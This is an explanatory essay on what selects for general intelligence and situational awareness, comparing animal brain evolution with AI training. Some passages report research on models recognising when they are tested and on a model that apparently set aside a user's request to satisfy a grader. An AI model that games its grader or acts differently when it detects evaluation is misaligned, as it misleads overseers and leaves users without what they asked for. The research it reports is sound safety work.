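# What Selects for General Intelligence and Situational Awareness in Trained Agents

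## What is being asked, and what do evolution and training have in common?

General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including new ones, with the same cognitive machinery. Humans have a great deal of it, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to produce it in machines. They do this mostly by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal settings so that its outputs score better. Natural selection also works through repeated small changes, and it produced human minds without anyone aiming for them. Researchers therefore look to evolution for hints about training. They ask under what conditions brains became large and flexible, and whether similar conditions would favor flexibility in an artificial agent.

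Being useful is not enough to make an ability evolve. Human intelligence looks very useful. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the city of Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as examples of how much control humans have over their surroundings. Yet nearly all other animals manage without anything like human intelligence. Jumping spiders have brains that would fit on a pinhead, and *Arthropod Intelligence?* notes that they often behave in ways that would pass for intelligent in a vertebrate. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call the existence of general intelligence "a major evolutionary puzzle", because a specialised mechanism for a recurring problem is dependable and uses little energy, while a general one may need a lot of energy-intensive brain tissue and leads less reliably to surviving offspring.

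The answers matter for safety because an AI system that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that models can now often detect tests, which makes the results less trustworthy. The answers also matter for forecasting. One way to estimate the computation that human-level AI requires is to start from the computation that nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution, and how to interpret that figure depends on whether human-level intelligence was a likely outcome or a fluke.

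### How natural selection works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses one of Darwin's examples. Some wolves have longer legs than others. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups. Their pups tend to have long legs too, so over many generations long legs spread through the population.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the respects that matter. None of these conditions requires foresight. Some populations meet all three and still do not evolve, because selection keeps returning them to the same mix of variants.

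A selection pressure is any feature of an environment that makes carriers of one trait leave more copies, or earn more reward, than carriers of another. Scarce, fast prey, for example, puts a selection pressure on wolves' legs. Fitness, in biology, is expected reproductive success. It is easily confused with doing well in the everyday sense, which is a serious mistake when the trait is intelligence. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, argue that cognition can evolve by selection like any other trait, provided that it varies, that the variation is heritable and that it affects fitness in a particular environment. Cognition does vary. In the species with the largest samples, individuals' success rates on common cognitive tasks ranged almost continuously from 25% to 100%. The link to fitness is harder to establish. In humans, general intelligence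 is associated with success at school and work, better health and longer survival, but, as Cauchoix and Chaine point out, not necessarily with having more children who go on to reproduce.

### How training works

The models in question are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter, and training changes these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training, pretraining and post-training. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training.

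In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. For the sentence "The wolf chased the deer," the training program gives the network the first four words, and the network assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose it gives "deer" 20%. The program computes an error, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.61. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Given the same words again, the network might assign "deer" 21%, for an error of 1.56. The program repeats this process over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. No one programs in the rules of grammar or facts about what wolves eat. Training strengthens internal representations of these things when they help with prediction, because they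 lower the error.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, called a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually simple example. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program gave each answer a reward based mainly on whether the final result was correct. Each reward was then compared with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are).

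Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the words in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, but it limits how far a single update can move the model. It repeats this with new questions, 32 per step, for 10,400 steps.

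The reward depended on the result and the format, not on the method of reasoning. Selecting for outcomes still changed how the model reasoned. Over the run, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Like the wolves, the 16 answers vary, some do better than others, and those that do better affect what comes next. In training, "fitness" can therefore mean how strongly the process reinforces a behaviour or way of thinking. The training environment, which corresponds to the wolves' habitat, consists of the tasks, data, feedback and other agents that a system meets while its parameters are changing. But the answers all alter one network instead of producing offspring, and pretraining doesn't even have competing variants, since the program calculates the correction directly. How much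 these differences matter depends on the mathematics of the two processes.

### Three abilities that come apart

Burkart and colleagues describe intelligence in animals as acquiring new knowledge, using it in familiar and unfamiliar settings, and solving new problems. They contrast this with the behaviour of the digger wasp, which measures a hole before placing a larva and its food inside. If the wasp is interrupted at any point, it has to start the sequence again from the beginning, so its behaviour looks clever only when nothing unusual happens.

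In the AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the researcher Richard Ngo describes several ways an AI system can be general. It can cope with a wide range of environments, learn a new task from a couple of demonstrations, or act coherently for weeks rather than hours. Ngo thinks these belong together because memorised rules of thumb are enough in a narrow domain with plenty of data, but not in any of these cases.

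Psychologists take a more statistical approach. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor, *g*, typically explains around 40% of the variance in scores. Similar patterns turn up in rodents and primates. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that *g* is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait, so a pattern in test scores can't settle how the underlying processes work or evolved. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* traces much of the confusion to definitions, some of which refer to results on tasks and others to the processes behind them. The definition at the start of this section covers both, since it requires solving a wide range of problems and doing so with shared machinery. It must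 include the machinery because that is what a body or a training run has to spend resources building.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or deployed, and its use of that knowledge. Strategic awareness is the ability to represent how gaining or keeping influence over the world would serve one's aims, and to use that understanding in planning. Carlsmith, whose definition this follows closely, suggests a rough check of whether the system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it uses those answers when it makes plans.

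Sources differ on whether strategic awareness is part of situational awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats it as the fourth of five levels of situational awareness, while *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the two separately. Keeping them separate is better here, because real systems can have one without the other.

The simplest case is a chess engine such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. Carlsmith counts it as a genuine planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to winning. But that model covers only the game. AlphaZero can beat any human at chess without being generally intelligent, knowing that it is a program, or understanding what influence over the world would be useful for.

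A language model, by contrast, can correctly report that it is a language model and explain how developers train such models, while making no plans. Recognising a situation is different from acting on it, and there is some direct evidence of a gap between the two. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They found the direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two kinds of prompt, then used it to tell ordinary conversations from test questions. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet on 1,000 prompts from a test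 of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of having recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which ones did. This evidence is tentative, since test questions also read differently from chat and the signal may partly track style.

An agent that plans around its grader is a different case. A grader is one kind of overseer, meaning any person or program that grades, monitors or corrects an agent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from an RL run without safety training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one transcript, the user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data reveals a grader that rewards even ones. The model explicitly sets the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. This is reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they are expected to score well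 with the grader. The researchers picked the transcript as an illustration, so it shows that reward-seeking happens but not how often. The model uses knowledge of its situation only to satisfy one grader with one answer, which requires no conception of influence over the wider world. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing the reward process at all, so scoring well doesn't require a conception of the grader either.

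### Useful, worth the cost, within reach

People often argue that selection or training will produce each of these abilities because it would help the agent do better. This argument conflates three questions.

1. Would the ability help?
2. Would the benefit exceed the cost?
3. Do small improvements, each of which pays for itself, lead to it?

How useful an ability is depends on the environment. A strong memory for places helps a bird that stores food and has to find it again, but is much less useful to one that eats all its food right away.

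Net benefit also depends on a trait's drawbacks, which can differ enormously between settings. An animal with a flexible mind uses energy to run it and has to learn slowly and with effort, while a specialised mechanism works quickly from the start. In the *DeepSeek-R1* run just described, the reward had no term for brevity, so the model could reason at length without penalty, up to a cap of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the developers later doubled. Training might therefore not penalise a habit that would take too much of an animal's energy or time.

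Reachability is the condition people most often forget. The standard example is the eye, which could evolve, impossible as that looks, because a light-sensitive patch is already useful and each slight gain in sensitivity makes it a little more so. RL has the same requirement. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all score the group average, so the comparison gives the program nothing to reinforce, however valuable a right answer would have been. Burkart and colleagues raise the related possibility that specialised brain modules may evolve more readily because selection can add or alter one without disturbing the rest, though they report that other researchers dispute this. There is also dispute over whether many training environments contain a workable path to general intelligence or only a few do.

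In the AXRP interview, Ngo complains that some safety researchers reason too much from what an ideally intelligent agent would do, comparing this to designing a train by thinking about what happens near the speed of light. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, reasonably replies that if a person can think of a helpful strategy, a system smarter than that person can presumably think of it too. But this argument is about what would be useful to systems that are already very capable, and it doesn't establish what training rewards along the way.

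The distinction matters most when an ability is missing. A lineage may have kept a small brain for millions of years because the drawbacks of a bigger one would have outweighed the benefits, or because a bigger one would have helped greatly but no series of beneficial steps led to it. The same two explanations could apply to a trained model that never reasons about its grader.

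## When does a costly general mind pay for itself?

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, roughly twelve times as much per gram as the rest of the body. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, lists other burdens: children grow slowly and need years of parental care, large heads make birth difficult, and some mental illnesses come with a complex brain. According to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, the female pelvis changed to let large-headed babies through, which required more energy, and human pregnancies became short for a primate. Parents and children bear much of this burden before the brain has learned anything useful.

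In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis, according to which a smaller gut freed energy for a larger brain. At rest, humans use about as much energy as expected for a mammal their size, despite the large brain, so some other organ must be using less. Gut tissue also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. A small gut is only enough for an animal that eats rich, easily digested food, so on this view a better diet helped make a larger brain possible.

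Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik later proposed a broader version, the expensive brain hypothesis. It holds that an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less on anything else, including movement, growth and reproduction. Suppose an animal uses 100 units of energy a day, including 5 on its brain, 15 on its gut and 10 on reproduction. Doubling the brain would require another 5 units. The animal could find 5% more food every day, even in the worst season, or manage with a gut a third smaller, or halve the energy it uses on reproduction. The expensive tissue hypothesis predicts that large brains go with small guts. Under the expensive brain hypothesis, large brains can also go with a reliable food supply or slow breeding. Researchers can test for these patterns by comparing species.

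Both hypotheses concern how an animal can supply the energy a large brain needs, but they don't explain why growing one would leave it with more descendants than putting the same energy directly into offspring. For that to happen, the brain has to do something a low-energy, fixed response can't.

### When learning beats a fixed response

The best-developed theory on this question is about learning, which is only part of intelligence. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens asked how the value of learning depends on when the world changes. According to Bergman and Feldman's summary in *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), he concluded that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within one. If the world never changes, selection can build in the right response from birth, and a learner wastes time rediscovering it. Learning is also useless when the world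 changes from moment to moment, because what an animal has learned no longer applies.

In a made-up example, an animal repeatedly chooses between two foods, one of which is good, and scores 1 for each right choice. An animal that can learn guesses for its first 10 decisions and is right half the time, then is right 90% of the time. Its learning machinery lowers its score by 0.05 per decision. Over 100 decisions, it makes 5 right choices while guessing and 81 afterwards, an average of 0.86 per decision, or 0.81 after that deduction. Over 20 decisions, it makes 5 and then 9, an average of 0.70, or 0.65 after the deduction. Over a life of *n* decisions (10 or more), its average after the deduction is 0.85 − 4/*n*.

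Its rival follows a fixed rule that uses no resources. If the same food has been good for thousands of generations, selection may have made the rule right 95% of the time. In that case the learner loses no matter how long it lives, because its average never reaches 0.85. If the good food changes at random between generations, the fixed rule is right only half the time, and the learner wins if it lives for at least 12 decisions.

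Frequent change within a lifetime limits how much a learner can gain. If the good food switched every 20 decisions and the learner had to start again each time, it would average 0.65 even if it lived for thousands of decisions. If the good food switched at random at every decision, the learner could do no better than guess and would score 0.45, less than a rule that's right half the time.

Animals can also copy each other. *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals* reviews models in which genetic inheritance works best when the environment varies little, copying works best at intermediate levels of variation, and individual trial and error works best when variation is so high that other animals' knowledge is unreliable.

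In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) checked the theory by simulating animals that learned by adjusting a neural network. Each of 1,000 animals had a network of 10 units that predicted the quality of a food from a cue such as its colour. At the start of its life, an animal sampled foods, compared their real quality with its predictions and adjusted four of the network's connections. It spent the rest of its 500 time steps choosing among five foods at a time. Animals that gathered more energy had more offspring, which inherited the parent's starting network but nothing it had learned.

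When the link between cue and quality shifted slightly once every 100 generations, learning tended to disappear, because genetic change alone could keep up. When it shifted every generation, the animals evolved to spend about 17 steps on learning. This is what Stephens's theory predicts. Learning evolved less easily when only a few foods were any good. Kozielska and Weissing had expected it to matter more in that case, because mistakes would do more harm. But most of the foods a learner sampled were worthless, so they gave it little information about where the good ones were. RL has a similar problem when none of a model's answers earns a reward.

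Kozielska and Weissing also had to help learning get started by fixing the learning period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. A random network gains nothing from a learning period, so selection would otherwise have shortened the period to zero before the network could use it. Learning did disappear and come back in some runs, but the simulation is better evidence that learning can persist than that it can arise from nothing.

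### Many problems, little memory

Stephens's requirement that the world change between generations is too strict. Dridi and Lehmann (2015) show in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* that selection can favor learning even in a world that never changes, provided that it contains many different problems. The animal in their model has a limited number of memory slots. It can fill a slot at birth with an innate response, which is always right but deals with only one problem. Or it can leave the slot open, learn a less reliable response to whatever problem it meets, and overwrite that response later.

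Suppose there are *N* problems and *m* slots, all of them innate. A mutant with one open slot does better if

*R* × (*N* − *m* + 1) × (*L* − *U*) > *C* − *U*

where *R* is the chance of meeting the same problem twice in a row, and *C*, *L* and *U* are the payoffs for a correct innate response, a learned response and a guess. The right side is what the mutant gives up on the one problem it no longer handles innately. The left side is what it gains, on average, across all the problems for which it has no innate response.

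With 20 slots and payoffs of 10, 5.5 and 1, a learned response is worth only about half as much as an innate one, and the mutant gives up 9. If there are 150 problems in batches of 10, and a new batch arrives about once every 12 steps, *R* is about 0.09 and the gain is about 54, so learning spreads. With only 25 problems, the gain is 2.6 and learning doesn't spread. It also doesn't spread if all 150 problems come mixed together, because the animal has usually overwritten a lesson before it needs it again, so the gain is only 3.9.

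Selection can favour learning when the world is too varied for an animal to be born with all the answers, as long as the animal encounters that variety a little at a time. This condition probably applies to training more directly than Stephens's does, because a network has a fixed number of weights and its developers decide how many kinds of problem it is trained on.

### Short and dangerous lives

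In the example of the two foods, a fixed rule that's right 75% of the time does worse than the learner over 100 decisions (0.75 against 0.81) but better over 20 (0.75 against 0.65). Learning puts the learner behind at the start, and 20 decisions are too few for it to catch up.

Danger has the same effect as a short natural lifespan. If every decision carries a 1% risk of death, the learner averages about 0.81 per decision. At 5% it averages 0.69, and at 10% only 0.59, because about two learners in three die before they've finished guessing. A mouse that an owl will probably catch within months therefore benefits less from slow, demanding learning than an elephant does.

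More detailed models mostly give the same result. In Kozielska and Weissing's simulation, learning evolved less often when they cut the lifespan from 500 steps to 50. *Should dispersers be fast learners?* describes a model in which very short lives leave no time to learn, so investment in learning doesn't evolve. *The importance of life history and population regulation* reports that long-lived animals with few offspring relied more on individual learning and less on copying. This effect largely vanished when the penalty for individual learning was 1% instead of 5%, and it grew when the penalty was 10%.

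But octopuses learn well and often live for less than two years. Liedtke and Fromhage (2019), in *Need for speed*, argue that a short life can favour better learning. They simulated foragers that needed practice before they could handle the most valuable foods within a day. Investment in learning speed peaked when life was just long enough to master one of these foods and benefit from it. Investment fell as lives got longer, because slow learners also had time to master the food.

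The same thing happens in the example of the two foods. Suppose a better brain cuts the guessing phase from 10 decisions to 5. An animal that makes 100 decisions gains 0.02 per decision, while one that makes 20 gains 0.10. If the better brain uses an extra 0.05 per decision, only the short-lived animal should grow it. So a short life makes it less likely that learning is worthwhile at all, but where an animal can't get by without learning, a short life makes fast learning more valuable. Liedtke and Fromhage add that their argument doesn't cover contests with other animals, such as deception or hunting, where an arms race can keep investment high even in long-lived animals.

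### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

So far we have treated an animal's lifespan as fixed, but intelligence can change it. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they protect animals from environmental challenges. Cauchoix and Chaine say that brains do this by producing suitable behaviour in new situations. For example, a bird that can work out how to open an unfamiliar seed can survive a winter when its usual food fails.

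This can make a large brain worthwhile where it otherwise wouldn't be. Take the animals that face a 5% risk of death at each decision, and suppose the risk falls to 1% once a learner has finished guessing. The learner can then expect to make about 68 decisions in its life and score about 55, while an animal with a fixed rule that's right half the time can expect 20 decisions and a score of 10. Without the drop in risk, the learner would score only about 14.

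The hypothesis makes evidence about lifespan harder to interpret. If large-brained species live longer, that could be because long lives make large brains worth having or because large brains lengthen lives, and each effect can strengthen the other. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) cite studies that link large brains to long lives in mammals, birds and amphibians, and one that found the reverse in whales and dolphins.

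### Culture and two routes to a large brain

An animal that learns alone learns slowly, and its discoveries are lost when it dies. Copying others can let it skip much of the guessing phase. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) built a formal model of how this affects brain size. The model rests on three assumptions.

1. A larger brain is costly, so other things being equal it lowers fitness.
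2. A larger brain can store and manage more adaptive knowledge, such as where to find water or how to make a tool.
3. More adaptive knowledge raises fitness, through survival, reproduction or both.

In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, an animal with an empty brain of size 10 has a 1% risk of dying before it reproduces. With an empty brain of size 50 the risk is 25%, and at size 100 death is certain. Knowledge lowers the risk, by more in some environments than in others. An animal that learns alone gains knowledge in proportion to its brain size, while one that learns from others gets some fraction of what they know, and neither can know more than its brain can hold. The simulation started with 50 groups of 10 small-brained animals that knew nothing and never learned from others, and ran for 200,000 generations.

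Under most settings, the simulated animals kept learning mainly by themselves. Some still evolved large brains, in environments where a little knowledge greatly improved survival. Basava and colleagues call this the Asocial Brain Hypothesis. They reason that a solitary learner has to search a huge space of possible actions without help from its neighbours, and does best to stop exploring early and use what it knows. In their view, how large its brain can grow depends mainly on how many calories a clever enough animal can get from its surroundings. Among the simulated solitary species, larger brains were correlated with less social learning (−0.23) and a shorter learning period (−0.53). They proposed octopuses and their relatives as a test case.

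On the social route, knowledge lets a group support more members, and a larger group holds more knowledge for the young to copy. Larger brains then become an advantage because there is more knowledge to store. In simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, brain size had a correlation of 0.72 with group size among species that relied mainly on copying, compared with 0.42 among solitary species, even though the model had no built-in direct link between the two.

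In a few of the social species, knowledge piled up over generations until an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of discovering as much alone. Bigger brains then allowed more culture, which in turn favoured still bigger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues propose that this happened to humans, and they find that it requires several conditions to hold at once.

The most important condition is accurate copying. When the simulation began with animals that already copied each other, culture could accumulate over a wide range of conditions once learners picked up more than about 85% of what the animals they copied knew. When it began with solitary learners, which is more realistic, they had to pick up nearly 100%. The modellers acknowledge that their assumptions somewhat disfavoured copying, so these thresholds may be too high. Solitary learning also has to be good enough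 to produce knowledge worth copying, but not so good that nobody needs to copy. Finally, knowledge has to bring substantial benefits in the animals' environment.

The remaining condition, surprisingly, is that selection for knowledge can't be too strong. When the most knowledgeable animals had far more offspring than the rest, brains grew quickly at first, because solitary learning was the fastest way to get ahead. But the population lost the variation in copying that it needed to switch to social learning, and it often died out. Copying works better in the long run, but a population first has to get through a period when nobody knows much and copying does worse than solitary learning.

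These results show that the mechanism can work, but not that it produced the human brain. Muthukrishna and colleagues chose the range of settings, so the share of runs that ended in runaway culture isn't an estimate of how often it happens in nature. A separate simulation in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also produced a runaway process, which was more likely when some of the copied behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

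Competition could also have driven a runaway process. Gavrilets modelled the ability to collaborate, which makes a group's joint efforts more effective but lowers the individual's fitness. This ability rarely evolved when groups worked against nature, such as by driving off predators, because individuals could share the benefit without doing the work. It evolved much more readily when groups competed with each other, because a group's success depended on its effort relative to its rivals', so more effort always helped. Even then, the loss of fitness had to be small. For groups of eight, the theoretical limit is a loss of about 30% of fitness per unit of ability. In the simulations, the ability stayed low when the loss was 40% and rose when it was 20%.

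### General or specialised?

The cultural brain model represents knowledge as a single number, so knowing a lot about nuts benefits an animal as much as knowing a lot about leopards. The model also leaves open whether the animal learned through one general mechanism or several specialized ones. This matters because the previous section defined general intelligence by shared machinery.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik argue that other mammals also have some general intelligence. They rely partly on correlations between rodents' and primates' scores on different tests, although they accept that researchers still need to check what these correlations measure. Their explanation of how general intelligence could evolve despite its disadvantages is close to the cultural brain hypothesis. General learning is slow and risky for an animal on its own, but it becomes much more dependable if the young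 grow up around skilled adults who show them what is worth learning.

Burkart and colleagues also argue that specialised skills aren't evidence against general intelligence, because such skills can arise in two ways. Some develop automatically, with the same content in every member of the species. Others are acquired through general learning and become fast and automatic with practice. Reading must be the second kind in humans, because practised readers recognise words without effort, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for reading to have evolved as a specialised skill. They conclude that animal minds contain both kinds of skill, in proportions that vary between species.

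The main reply is that selection usually acts on the ability to solve particular problems. A jay looking for its hidden seeds gains nothing that winter from being better at puzzles in general. Cauchoix and Chaine choose work on food hoarding and brood parasitism (laying eggs in other birds' nests) as the research that best connects an ecological problem to the cognition that solves it. In both, memory for places is a natural candidate for specialised selection. Correlated test scores don't refute this view, since a healthy, calm and well-fed animal may do better on every test even if each test draws on a separate ability.

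The reply is persuasive about what selection does most of the time, but it is weaker than it seems. Specialised abilities are easier to study because the researcher knows which problem to set, so they would dominate the best evidence even if general abilities were common. The models also give little reason to expect a purely specialised or purely general mind. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, the best use of memory is often a mixture of innate and learned responses. When learned responses are nearly as good as innate ones, it can even be best to have no innate responses. No known animal lacks innate responses, which led Dridi and Lehmann to suggest that something prevents learning in nature from coming close to perfect.

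Kozielska and Weissing sketch how one brain could combine general and specialised abilities. A large shared network would process all the incoming information, and small separate outputs for feeding, avoiding predators and mating would each learn from it. Selection could then improve one output without disturbing the others, while a better shared network would help them all. An animal built this way would show both specialised skills and correlated test scores, so adult performance alone can't show whether a skill is built in or comes from general learning. The animal's development is more informative. A skill that appears on schedule in an animal raised without the relevant experience is probably built in, while one that varies with the animal's early experience suggests general learning.

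## What do comparisons between species show?

Biologists mostly test models of when a large brain is a net advantage by comparing living species, since they can't rerun millions of years of evolution. If complicated social lives favour large brains, the species with the most complicated societies should have larger brains than their relatives. If difficult foraging favours them, the species with the hardest foraging should. Decades of these comparisons have produced many correlations and a lot of disagreement.

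### How a phylogenetic comparison works

Big animals tend to have big brains, so researchers first adjust for body size. Across the 128 primate species compared in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022), brain volume rises roughly with body mass to the power of 0.59. A primate twice as heavy as another should therefore have a brain about 1.5 times as large. If its brain is twice as large, its relative brain size (brain size divided by the size expected for its body mass) is about a third higher than the other's.

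Shared ancestry is a subtler problem. Suppose there are eight species. Four are lemurs that live in groups of 4 or 6 and have brains of 10 or 12 cubic centimetres. The other four are monkeys that live in groups of 24 or 26 and have brains of 30 or 32 cubic centimetres. Group size and brain size are unrelated among the lemurs and among the monkeys, but their correlation across all eight species is 0.99.

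The eight species may not be independent pieces of evidence. Large groups and large brains may each have appeared only once, in an ancestor of the monkeys, and the monkeys may have inherited both. That ancestor may also have changed its diet or become active by day, and either change would fit the brain data as well as the larger groups do.

Most researchers now correct for this with phylogenetic generalised least squares. Ordinary regression fits a line through the species and treats each one's distance from the line as independent. The phylogenetic version assumes that close relatives deviate from the line in similar ways, and more similarly the longer they shared an ancestry. A parameter called lambda sets the strength of the correction. At 0 the species are treated as unrelated, and at 1 they are treated as being as similar as they would be if the trait had drifted at random along the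 branches of the family tree. *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton, 2017) found values close to 1 for primate brains, so ignoring ancestry would be a serious mistake.

Grabowski and colleagues object that the usual comparison treats brains as if they adapt instantly. A monkey whose ancestors started eating leaves a million years ago counts the same as one whose ancestors started 20 million years ago. In their own model, each lineage's brain size moves gradually towards an optimum that depends on its diet and social life, at a speed estimated from the data. If a lineage covers half the remaining distance every 5 million years, then 10 million years after a change of diet it should be three-quarters of the way to its new optimum. The method requires reconstructing what extinct ancestors ate and how they mated, mostly by working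 backwards from living species. Cauchoix and Chaine count this reliance on present conditions as one of the two main drawbacks of comparative work, along with its inability to establish causes.

### Social and ecological explanations

In 1966 Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs, suggested that social life had driven the evolution of primate intelligence, and Nicholas Humphrey developed the idea in 1976. A monkey living in a group has to deal with others that remember what it did and may be trying to get the better of it, whereas the trees it forages in don't react to its plans.

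In their Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten stress the competitive side of this, such as manipulating and outwitting companions. Their evidence included reports of monkeys and apes deceiving each other. These reports are good evidence that primates deceive, but deception could be a result of having a large brain rather than the reason it grew. *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness* points out that other versions of the social hypothesis emphasise learning from companions or cooperating with them.

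Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis is that primates evolved large brains to keep track of relationships in stable groups. In 1992 Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates using the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer, involved in memory and learning) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera with larger ratios lived in larger groups, while the ratio had no visible relationship with the percentage of fruit in the diet. These results seemed to clearly favor social life over food as the explanation for larger brains, although Dunbar's analysis did not correct for shared ancestry.

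Ecological intelligence hypotheses attribute large brains to the problems of finding and extracting food. In 1980 Tim Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey found that primates' relative brain size differed with diet and with the size of the home range, the area an animal uses. Leaves are easy to find, but fruit ripens at different times in scattered trees, so a fruit-eater benefits from remembering where and when to look. Fruit also often has a tough skin, which makes it harder to extract.

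### Diet and society in primates

Two later studies of mating systems disagreed. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species where several males and several females mate within a group. Alex DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that each team took its result as support for the social brain hypothesis, arguing that the mating system it had linked to the largest brains was the most socially complex. If the hypothesis can explain both results, neither is a strong test of it.

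DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, re-examined the question using data from 144 primate species and correcting for shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size. None of the measures of sociality predicted brain size.

This correlation doesn't show that searching for fruit favoured cleverness, because two other explanations predict it too. Fruit supplies more energy than leaves, so it could have removed a limit on brains that were growing for some other reason. *Whatever you want*, a review of inconsistent results in this field, includes the possibility that large brains came first and their owners then needed richer food.

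Powell and colleagues then showed that such results can depend on the dataset. They ran the same analysis on two collections of primate data, testing home range, group size, diet, activity by day or night, and life on the ground or in trees as predictors of brain size. In the first collection, larger brains were associated with larger home ranges and daytime activity. In the second, only home range was statistically significant. When they restricted both collections to the same species and used identical brain measurements, so that only the field data on behaviour differed, diet was the significant predictor in the first collection and home range in the second.

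The data behind these comparisons are less precise than they appear. In one population of yellow baboons, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Estimates of group size differ about twentyfold between baboon populations, and estimates of home range differ about a hundredfold. A comparison that gives each species a single average therefore depends heavily on which field studies it uses.

Group size predicted brain volume poorly in both of Powell and colleagues' collections. It became a clear predictor only when they restricted the analysis to species in a 1981 set of brain measurements, which supporters of the social brain hypothesis had mainly relied on. The behavioural effects were also small. Body mass alone explained 77% of the variation in brain volume in one collection and 73% in the other, and adding all five features raised these figures only to 80% and 75%.

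Using their gradual model, Grabowski and colleagues found that both diet and social life affected brain size. Whether a species was a specialised leaf-eater, its mating system and its group size together explained 31% of the variation that remained after allowing for body mass. The model predicts that if a fruit-eating lineage in which a male's range overlaps those of several females who live apart switched to groups where several males and females mate, its brain would be about three times as large after 73 million years, the age of the family tree. Group size had a slightly negative effect, which came from the lemurs and their relatives.

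So the type of society may matter even if the number of companions doesn't. But one of the largest increases in this model coincides with a single early change in the lineage that led to monkeys and apes. This raises much the same problem as the eight imaginary species, because we can't tell from a single event which of many possible causes was responsible.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 published analyses of primates. Sociality was consistently associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet was associated with relative brain size. A researcher who chooses relative brain size is therefore more likely to find that diet matters. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), Dunbar combines the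 social and dietary explanations. He proposes that primates that relied on large groups for protection against predators grew larger brains, but could do so only if they also ate more fruit. Powell and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this idea. They argued that if fruit merely supplies the energy, brain size should be more closely associated with diet than with home range, and in their data it wasn't.

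### Tests of behaviour

Another approach is to give many species the same problem. MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested the self-control of 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks, which Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) describe in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food in the same place several times, then watches the experimenter hide it somewhere else and has to resist going back to the old place.

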